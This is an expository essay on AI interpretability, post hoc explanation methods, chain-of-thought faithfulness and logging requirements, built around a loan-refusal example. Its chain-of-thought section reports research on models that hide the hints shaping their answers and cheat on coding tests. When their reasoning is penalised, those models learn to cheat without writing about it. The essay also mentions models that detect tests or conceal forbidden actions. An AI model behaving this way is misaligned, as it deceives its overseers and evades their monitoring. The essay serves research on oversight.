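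The 90% figure calls for some caution. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. In a supporting study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. But Cammarata co-wrote that study, and he and his co-authors all work at the start-up Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed an acquisition of, or partnership with, Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap's results are more reassuring because they worked in a programme run by a different company.

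If these results hold up, large language models are much more decomposable, in Lipton's sense, than most researchers believed. They would still be far from simulatable, because nobody can follow all the neurons of a large model at once, even if each has a sensible label.

### What developers can conclude before release

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, but now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring a model's activations for signs of misbehaviour that don't show up in its text. The team also investigates incidents, including cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

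One reason for the change appears in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. According to Lindsey, the company found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who rely on reading a model's text will therefore miss more than they used to. To find out what the model computed in a particular case, they have to look at its activations.

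The developer can conclude more from finding something than from finding nothing. Suppose the developer suspects that a model behaves well in tests because it has recognised them as tests. If the developer finds features for "this is a test", suppresses them and sees the behaviour get worse, it has good evidence that those features contributed to the good behaviour. It learns much less from finding no such features, because its tools may have missed them. A method that gives insight on a quarter of prompts, and captures a small part of the computation even then, can't show that a model is safe by finding nothing wrong.

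Probes have a similar limit. The DeepMind team thought that probes could already monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute, and its results support this for harmful requests. But a probe trained to detect harmful requests does not tell us about dangers that nobody thought to label.

### Who can use the findings

Mittelstadt distinguishes explanations for expert developers, for professionals who work with a system and for the people its outputs affect. Almost everything researchers have learned from features and neurons is for the first group. Engineers can use it to find faults, and investigators can use it to work out why an agent broke a rule, but a doctor with a patient waiting has no time to study an attribution graph.

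The other difficulty is that outsiders cannot study every model directly. Specialists anywhere can check the findings about Llama or Qwen, because their developers have published the weights. Only Anthropic, and anyone it gives access to, can repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Everybody else sees diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues call "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Such diagrams are a fair way to present research, but they would be a weak basis for a decision about somebody's loan or prison sentence, because the person affected could not tell what the company had left out.

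The refused applicant could check the three-weight rule herself, but she could not use even a perfect map of a large network's neurons. She might still benefit if the map showed the lender's engineers that the network counted moving house against applicants, and they fixed it. To give her a reason she could use herself, the lender would probably turn to a method that explains the network's output without examining its inner workings.

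## Do explanations computed after a decision give its real reasons?

Even if nobody can understand the inner workings of the lender's neural network, the lender can run it on altered versions of an application and see how the score changes. Many post hoc (after-the-fact) explanations come from experiments like this. They can correctly describe how the output depends on the inputs. But different methods measure different things, and a complicated model often has no single "real reason" for a decision.

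### Three ways to compute an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on similar inputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a message, and records the model's output for each copy. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

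Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z stands for each altered copy in turn, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words g may use. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gets smaller as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how far away a copy can be and still count. Usually g is a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

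LIME can reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and his co-authors used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. But LIME's weighted sum may fit badly if the model behaves irregularly even near the case in question, and highlighting parts of a photo can't explain why a model labels sepia pictures "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Mittelstadt prefers to call such approximations tools for deriving explanations, and notes that they are accurate only for a slice of the model.

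SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from a base value, the average output when nothing is known about the case. It then adds the features one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages over all possible orders. The credit for feature i, called its Shapley value, is

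φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features, S stands for each set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For a weighted sum with independent features, the formula reduces to weight × (value − average), which is how the refused applicant's credits of −20, −24 and −2 came about.

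Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a model's output among the features that satisfies three conditions. The credits must add up to the output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. This is a good argument for Shapley values, but the proof applies only after someone decides what counts as "missing". A program might replace a missing income with the average income, with incomes drawn from the training data, or with the income of one approved customer, and each choice can produce different credits. The number of combinations doubles with every feature and passes a million at 20, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

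Counterfactual explanations come from a search. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their preferred distance divides each change by how much that feature typically varies, and tends to leave most features alone.

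The search can produce people who could not exist. In the test on law students, the data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the program suggested values like 0.3 and −0.4. When Wachter's team allowed only 0 and 1, the program changed every black student's race to white, which was good evidence that the network treated them differently because of race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. With images, the same kind of search often finds a change that people can barely see, so the counterfactual is true but gives them almost no information.

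### Correct methods that disagree

These methods can disagree even about a model with only two inputs, A and B. Suppose the model outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that A and B are both present, so the answer is yes.

If the model requires both A and B, removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0. A removal test therefore gives each a credit of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1. The Shapley formula averages over the two orders in which A and B can be added. Whichever is added second gets all the credit, so each averages 0.5.

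If either A or B is enough for a yes, removing one changes nothing, so the removal test gives each a credit of 0, even though removing both would change the model's output to no. Under the Shapley formula, whichever is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders again gives each 0.5.

| Model | Removal test (A, B) | Shapley values (A, B) | Smallest change that gives "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
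| Both needed | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | Remove either one |
| Either suffices | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | Remove both |

The credit LIME gives each input depends on σ. If LIME samples all four combinations of A and B equally often, a very large σ gives each input a credit of 0.5 in both models. As σ shrinks, each credit approaches 1 in the model that needs both inputs and 0 in the model where either suffices.

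All of these results are correct. The removal test shows whether the answer would change without one input, while Shapley values divide the output fairly among the inputs. Someone who has only the Shapley values can't work out which of the two models produced them.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in loan refusal letters. The procedure uses a form of Shapley value to measure how much each factor contributed to the applicant's risk score, and selects the factors with the largest contributions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure divides the 4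 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

A removal test would have identified the right factors here, but it would fail if either problem alone were enough to add the 4 points. Both would then get a credit of 0, and neither would appear in the letter.

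### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending, because the judge will believe the explanation.

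Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

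Researchers therefore test explanations against the model. For an explanation that names a set of features R, two common measures are

comprehensiveness = score(full input) − score(input without R)

sufficiency = score(full input) − score(only R)

If an explanation is faithful, removing the features it cites should lower the model's score for its answer a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those features should lower it little (low sufficiency). A third measure, infidelity, tests how well an explanation's numerical credits predict changes in the score when the inputs change.

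These tests can also conflict, as they do for the explanation "because of A" in the example above. If the model needs both inputs, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the explanation does perfectly on comprehensiveness. But keeping only A also lowers the score to 0, so it fails on sufficiency. If either input is enough, the results are reversed. An explanation that names both A and B passes both tests in both cases, but so would a list of all the inputs of any model. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the number of inputs an explanation can name.

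Shanklin's team showed that any one of three tests, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, can rank two explanations of the same output in the opposite order from the other two. They argue that no further experiment will show which test is correct, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what the explanation claims. "Because of A" could mean that the model needed A or that A was enough. Someone has to decide which claim matters for their purpose before testing it.

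Even then, it isn't obvious how to remove a feature. A program can black out part of a picture or replace it with grey, but either may produce an image unlike anything in the training data. If the model's score then falls, the cause may be the missing information or the strangeness of the picture. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed depending on what the testers put in place of the removed features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

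Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect a fully faithful explanation of a complex model, since any approximation loses information. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, then decide whether that is good enough. This is sensible, but a faithfulness score is useful only if it is reported with the test that produced it and the replacement values the test used.

### How often methods disagree in practice

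For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. They didn't include differences in the numbers themselves, which they considered impossible to compare across methods.

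The team then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement was worse for a model that sorted news by topic. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words appeared in the same position on both methods' lists.

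On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored the importance of whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically no agreement.

Krishna's team showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to see how people choose between conflicting explanations. The participants said that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed, but this is weak evidence of how common disagreement is, because the team had picked pairs with various levels of agreement. When giving reasons for their choices, participants cited a method's theory or how recent it was in 33% of cases. In 32%, they chose by plausibility, preferring the explanation that matched their intuition.

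Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that is only 12 people. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a Mozilla survey of 59 people who build AI systems, found little confidence in explanation tools, though only 19 finished the whole questionnaire.

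Later work makes some of this disagreement less alarming. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement says something about the methods only if they use the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature. Many published comparisons don't meet this condition, so the methods were measuring different quantities and their results need not agree. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to features that depend on one another or act together, and looks for groups of cases in which the methods do agree. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as informative. In the two-input model, for example, the removal test gives each input a credit of 1, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each, and together these results show that the model needs both inputs.

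These arguments help an expert who has time to investigate, but they don't give a refused applicant one answer. Settling on a single method doesn't always help either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that when researchers test an image model by covering parts of the picture with a grey square, the explanation can change with the size of the square.

The explanation also depends on the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that those with identical predictions could get very different explanations. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but models of different types, such as a linear model and one built from decision trees, agreed much less. The differing explanations could all be correct. If two features always occur together in the data, a model that needs both and a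 model that needs either one will make the same predictions for different reasons. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation of one model also applies to another that makes the same decisions.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc explanations are useful to a developer looking for faults, who wants the most revealing explanation available. They consider such explanations unsuitable when a bank has refused somebody a loan, since the bank may prefer one that the customer can't contest. Researchers have shown repeatedly that whoever provides a post hoc explanation can deliberately make it misleading. Bordt and colleagues' main point, though, is that the bank can choose among many defensible explanations without cheating.

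Whoever explains a decision can choose the method, its settings and the baseline, meaning the people with whom the applicant is compared. In a simple example with two groups, Bordt's team moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other by comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group. The choice is widest for counterfactuals. On a standard set of German credit data with 20 features, the team found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

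The bank also chooses the model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree-based model of the German data also worked for a simpler statistical model, even though both models made the same decision about the person. On breast cancer data, the team found it hard to distinguish SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy from those of the same model trained on random labels. Someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that the model trained on random labels had learned nothing useful.

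A regulator could fix the method, the baseline and the distance measure in advance, so that the bank couldn't pick them to suit the case. The rules can settle some of these choices. Shanklin's team argue that a refusal letter should compare the applicant with someone close to the pass mark, because the letter has to explain why the applicant didn't qualify. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. The US credit rules are less helpful when factors act together, because they don't specify whether the 4 points in the earlier example should be split.

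Outside examiners could then check that the bank had followed the rules. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner with the source code and training data could rule out manipulation, and that some methods have good default settings. But they say the examiner would still have no correct explanation to compare with the bank's, and could hardly prove that the bank should have trained a different network. They also think an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly.

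This last argument is convincing for discrimination. An examiner who runs thousands of applications through the model will learn more about how it treats women than from any number of letters, and Wachter's team also consider large-scale statistics the best tool for finding systematic bias. The argument is weaker for the individual applicant, who usually can't run the model and wants to know which entry in her file to check. An explanation produced by a fixed method could tell her, even if another method would have named something else. Fixed rules would therefore remove much of the bank's freedom in writing her letter, though the bank could still prefer models whose explanations are hard to contest.

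Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to leave the bank no discretion should forbid black boxes and favour readable models. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this where the parties' interests conflict. Readable models would still leave some discretion, since even the three-weight rule gave the lender several true counterfactuals to choose from.

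## Does a language model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. If the lender used such a model to assess applications, it might be able to read the trace instead of using LIME or SHAP. A trace often contains real steps towards the answer, especially when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing. But it can leave out the factor that decided the answer, and some kinds of training make this more likely.

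### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. The software adds each new piece to the input and runs the network again to get the next one. A reasoning model first writes a trace, often thousands of pieces long, then writes its answer with both the question and the trace in its input.

Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, training favours traces that help the model answer correctly, whether or not they describe what the network computed.

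Still, a trace looks like an ideal explanation because it is in plain language and comes with every answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that used traces also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. In medicine, 16 of 42 papers did so, and in autonomous systems, 17 of 27.

### Working or justification

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two roles for a reasoning trace. The trace can be part of the computation. A network does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text, so to multiply two long numbers it may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. The trace can also be a rationalisation, which justifies an answer the network would have given anyway.

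Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model relies on its written reasoning. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, changed one step of the reasoning (turning a 2 into a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model then gave a wrong answer, it had probably relied on the changed step. Gemma 2, a small open model, gave wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions about general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, so it seemed to rely more on its written reasoning on tasks that were harder for it. The type of error explained little of the difference, since wrong numbers misled the model in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic but 64.5% on harder arithmetic with several steps.

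The low figure for school arithmetic doesn't prove that those traces were useless, because the model still had the question and the earlier steps in its input and could redo the corrupted step without comment. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, generally followed the planted errors less often, which Jia and Mu attribute to its tendency to check its own work.

### Planting a hint

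Another way to test a trace is to influence the answer and see whether the trace mentions the influence. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. They then check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. They discard cases where the model didn't switch to the hinted answer, and calculate

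acknowledgment rate = (switches where the trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If the hint changed 30 answers and the trace acknowledged it in 12 of those cases, the rate is 40%.

This research began with Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they used cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in the reasoning traces. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long, detailed trace can still be incomplete.

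Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. The table gives the rates for five kinds of hint, counted in two ways. The first method used another language model to judge whether the trace had relied on the hint. The second searched for telltale words such as "professor" and used judges only if it found none.

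| Hint | Judged by a language model | Word search first |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer hidden in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading program | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion makes sense because a trace might mention the professor, then argue for C on purely chemical grounds. That trace would pass the word search but fail a judge's test of whether it relied on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge, nearly twice the figure from 2025, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) concludes that faithfulness, as these tests define it, is not an objective property of a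 model. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Newer models can still fail the test. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models on questions that each could usually answer. When given a simple hint toward a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. For two open models, the difference was only 3 points. Outsiders usually see only a summary of a commercial model's trace, and the summary may have left out some acknowledgments of the hint.

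### What an omission proves

A trace that leaves out the hint may still describe real steps. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that such traces often do more than justify an answer. Suppose a model is undecided between B and C. The professor's opinion might make it spend slightly longer on each argument for C, until the written arguments lead it to C. The trace then shows how the model reached C, but not why it gave those arguments more space.

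*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) offers evidence for this. A hint could change the answer by changing the trace, even when the trace never mentioned the hint. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more computation per question also raised the share of hints they mentioned, to as much as 90% in some settings. Many of these traces seem incomplete rather than false, though the refused applicant may care most about the missing part.

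Models can also justify answers misleadingly when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test that asked models two questions separately, "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for one commercial model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The low rates are encouraging, but the test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a model that consistently favoured applicants from one district.

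### When the model has to write

The hints described so far are easy to use. A model can use "the answer is C" without writing any steps, so it has little need to mention the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested clues that are harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with clues to the answers. In one clue, an email gave the answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta.

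METR tested whether a model needed its trace to use a clue by having it solve variations of the clue without writing any reasoning. METR counted the trace as necessary if the model gave the correct solution a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with clues that met this threshold, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of solving it.

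This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. A trace that contained the calculation could pass even if it claimed that the numbers came from a dream. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues. But a second model, which read the trace without seeing the clue, detected clue use 99.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well on easy clues.

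METR had prompted the models to use the clues nearly every time, which may also have made them mention the clues more. A correct answer to a very hard problem also looks suspicious if the trace contains no valid derivation. A loan refusal wouldn't raise the same suspicion, because a model can usually give respectable reasons for either approving or refusing the loan.

Dhoot and Hao found a similar effect of difficulty. One of their harder hints numbered the letters from A = 0 and gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the remainder is 2 and the hinted answer is C. Such hints raised no model's rate of silently giving the hinted answer by more than 5 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the models would have disclosed using the hints, because they may have been less likely to follow hints that took work.

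They measured how much a model needs its trace as

need = accuracy with a trace − accuracy when answering at once

A model that decodes every hint with a trace and 30% without one has a need of 70 points, the difference between the two rates. Need can vary between models on the same task. Most of the models had to write out their reasoning to multiply long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Low need didn't automatically lead to concealment, which stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. But later training could remove the habit of writing down reasoning where a model doesn't need to.

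Models need to write out their reasoning less as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after initial training can also reason better without writing out their steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives more evidence of this relationship and urges all leading developers to publish their figures.

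### What happens when developers grade the trace

Suppose a developer sees "let's cheat" in a model's written reasoning and lowers the score whenever such words appear. The model can then improve its score by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If the grader can't otherwise detect the cheating, training rewards both equally.

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an OpenAI experiment with a model that had to make software pass a set of tests. At first the model often wrote in its reasoning traces that it would skip the tests, and a second model that read the traces caught it. When OpenAI penalised the traces that the second model flagged, the first model cheated less, but almost all of its remaining cheating went undetected. The second model could read only the traces in this experiment, so a monitor that also saw the code might have caught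 more.

OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong optimization pressure on traces and has a policy against grading them directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), asks developers to consider how their decisions affect how useful traces are for monitoring.

Developers have failed to keep traces away from their graders. In 2026, OpenAI found it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Redwood thinks one or two people could have set up a process in a few weeks that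 would have caught most such errors.

OpenAI found no clear sign that accidentally grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning had made them less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but notes that OpenAI's overall measure might not have changed if a model had mentioned a worrying goal in one trace out of a thousand and then learned to leave it out. The review puts the chance of something like this at around 3%.

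Traces can also become misleading when nobody grades them. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The traces stopped matching what the model did in the run that included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but not in the other run. Two runs are too few to show that the penalty was responsible, but a policy against grading traces won't always keep them accurate.

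Training can also improve monitoring. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded traces for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitoring in three models whose traces had become less informative, and in models with ordinary traces. The reward doesn't guarantee a complete explanation, because a trace can predict a refusal perfectly and still leave out one of the refusal's causes.

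In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026), OpenAI reported the reassuring finding that models have trouble controlling what they write in their traces, even when instructed to. Eight months later, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. It expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

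### Asking the model afterwards

A user can also ask a model why it gave an answer. The model writes this explanation after the answer, based on the conversation so far, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the answer. A reasoning trace is written before the answer and could have affected it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59. When asked, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Inside the network, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answers.

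The explanation in the final answer is also less informative than the trace. Young used a rough count of telltale words and found that traces mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and final answers in about 28.6%. One open model from OpenAI mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Someone investigating a decision should therefore save the trace instead of relying on the model's later account.

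### Using a trace as evidence

Suppose a language model rejects the lender's applicant, and its trace gives two missed payments and her short time at her address as reasons. As with a post hoc explanation, she can use this to see which records to check. If the model also miscalculated in the trace how much of her income goes on debts, the lender's staff could find the faulty line and see whether correcting it changes the decision.

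The trace can't show that her surname played no part, because the model can respond to a surname, as it can to an easy hint, without mentioning it. To test whether the surname mattered, the lender would have to change it and rerun the application, preferably many times, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run.

Developers who watch for misbehaviour face the same asymmetry. A written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate, even if the model never carries it out. Finding no such plan is fairly reassuring if the misbehaviour would take reasoning too complicated for that model to do without writing it down, but much less reassuring if it would take only a simple choice.

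Even a faithful trace records only an agent's reasoning, not its actions. The trace may contain a plan to back up a database before deleting it, but an investigator needs a log of the commands to find out whether the backup ran.

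## Can an AI system's actions and outputs be traced?

A log of an agent's commands is one of the records that make AI systems traceable. With good records, people can trace how developers built a model, what the system did once it was running and, less reliably, where a finished text or picture came from. People can usually tell from these records what happened, but often not why the model did it.

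### How the model was built

Data lineage is the path each piece of training data took from its source into a model. To follow it, an auditor needs to know who collected the data and under what licence, who labelled it and with what instructions, and which version of the data went into which version of the model. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document answering questions like these.

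Developers who use other people's datasets often can't get this information. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets for *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) and found that popular sharing sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases.

The origin of training data can decide a lawsuit. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling in which a US court held that Anthropic's training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. A training record that listed only "books" couldn't have distinguished the lawfully obtained copies from the pirated ones.

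Authors generally can't find out whether a developer used their work. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Kochetkov calls this summary the only routine source of information for people who want to check whether a developer respected their objections. None of the 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents in the study creates a general duty to acknowledge the authors whose works went into a model.

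The Act requires more detail for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Providers must document where the training data came from and how they selected and labelled it. They must also keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and hold the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A company that builds on another company's general-purpose model should also receive information about the type and provenance of that model's data, according to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on EU data protection law.

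According to the course, the format of these documents doesn't matter much, but they must describe the version in use. In its example, a hospital changes the model behind a diagnosis tool without updating the documents. A regulator who relies on them may then order safeguards that are irrelevant to the current model. Failing to keep the necessary information can also lead to sanctions, even without any other breach of data protection law.

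A penalty doesn't bring back lost data, though. Suppose the lender from the earlier example stores its decisions but lets its customer database overwrite old values. It refuses the applicant in January. In March the credit bureau removes the other woman's account from her file, and in April she asks why the lender refused her. The lender runs her application again and gets 53, which is a pass. It can't compute any explanation of the original 23, because LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches all need the original inputs. An auditor couldn't tell whether the lender had used wrong data, applied an older rule or made a mistake. To avoid this, the lender has to save a copy of the inputs when it makes the decision, along with the version of the model that used them.

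### What a log has to contain

A useful log entry for the lender would include the time, the model version, the applicant's data as the model received them, the source of each figure, the score and the name of any employee who approved or changed the decision.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider mostly decides which events those are.

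The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scoring, so a lender and a regulator could disagree about whether a log without the applicant's data is good enough.

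Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws can change this period, especially data protection law, since logs may contain personal information. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

An agent needs a more elaborate log than a credit model, because it may take hundreds of steps and hand some of them to other agents. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution of storing the run as a tree of "spans". Each span is one unit of work, such as calling the model or using a tool, and records which larger piece of work it belongs to. Here is an invented run in which an agent handles a complaint about a faulty kettle.

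| Span | Part of | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Handle the complaint | – | Customer's message, model version, start and end times |
| 2. Check the order | Span 1 | Result: the customer paid 40 euros |
| 3. Choose a database query | Span 2 | Model's input and output |
| 4. Run the query | Span 2 | Order number, price returned (40 euros) |
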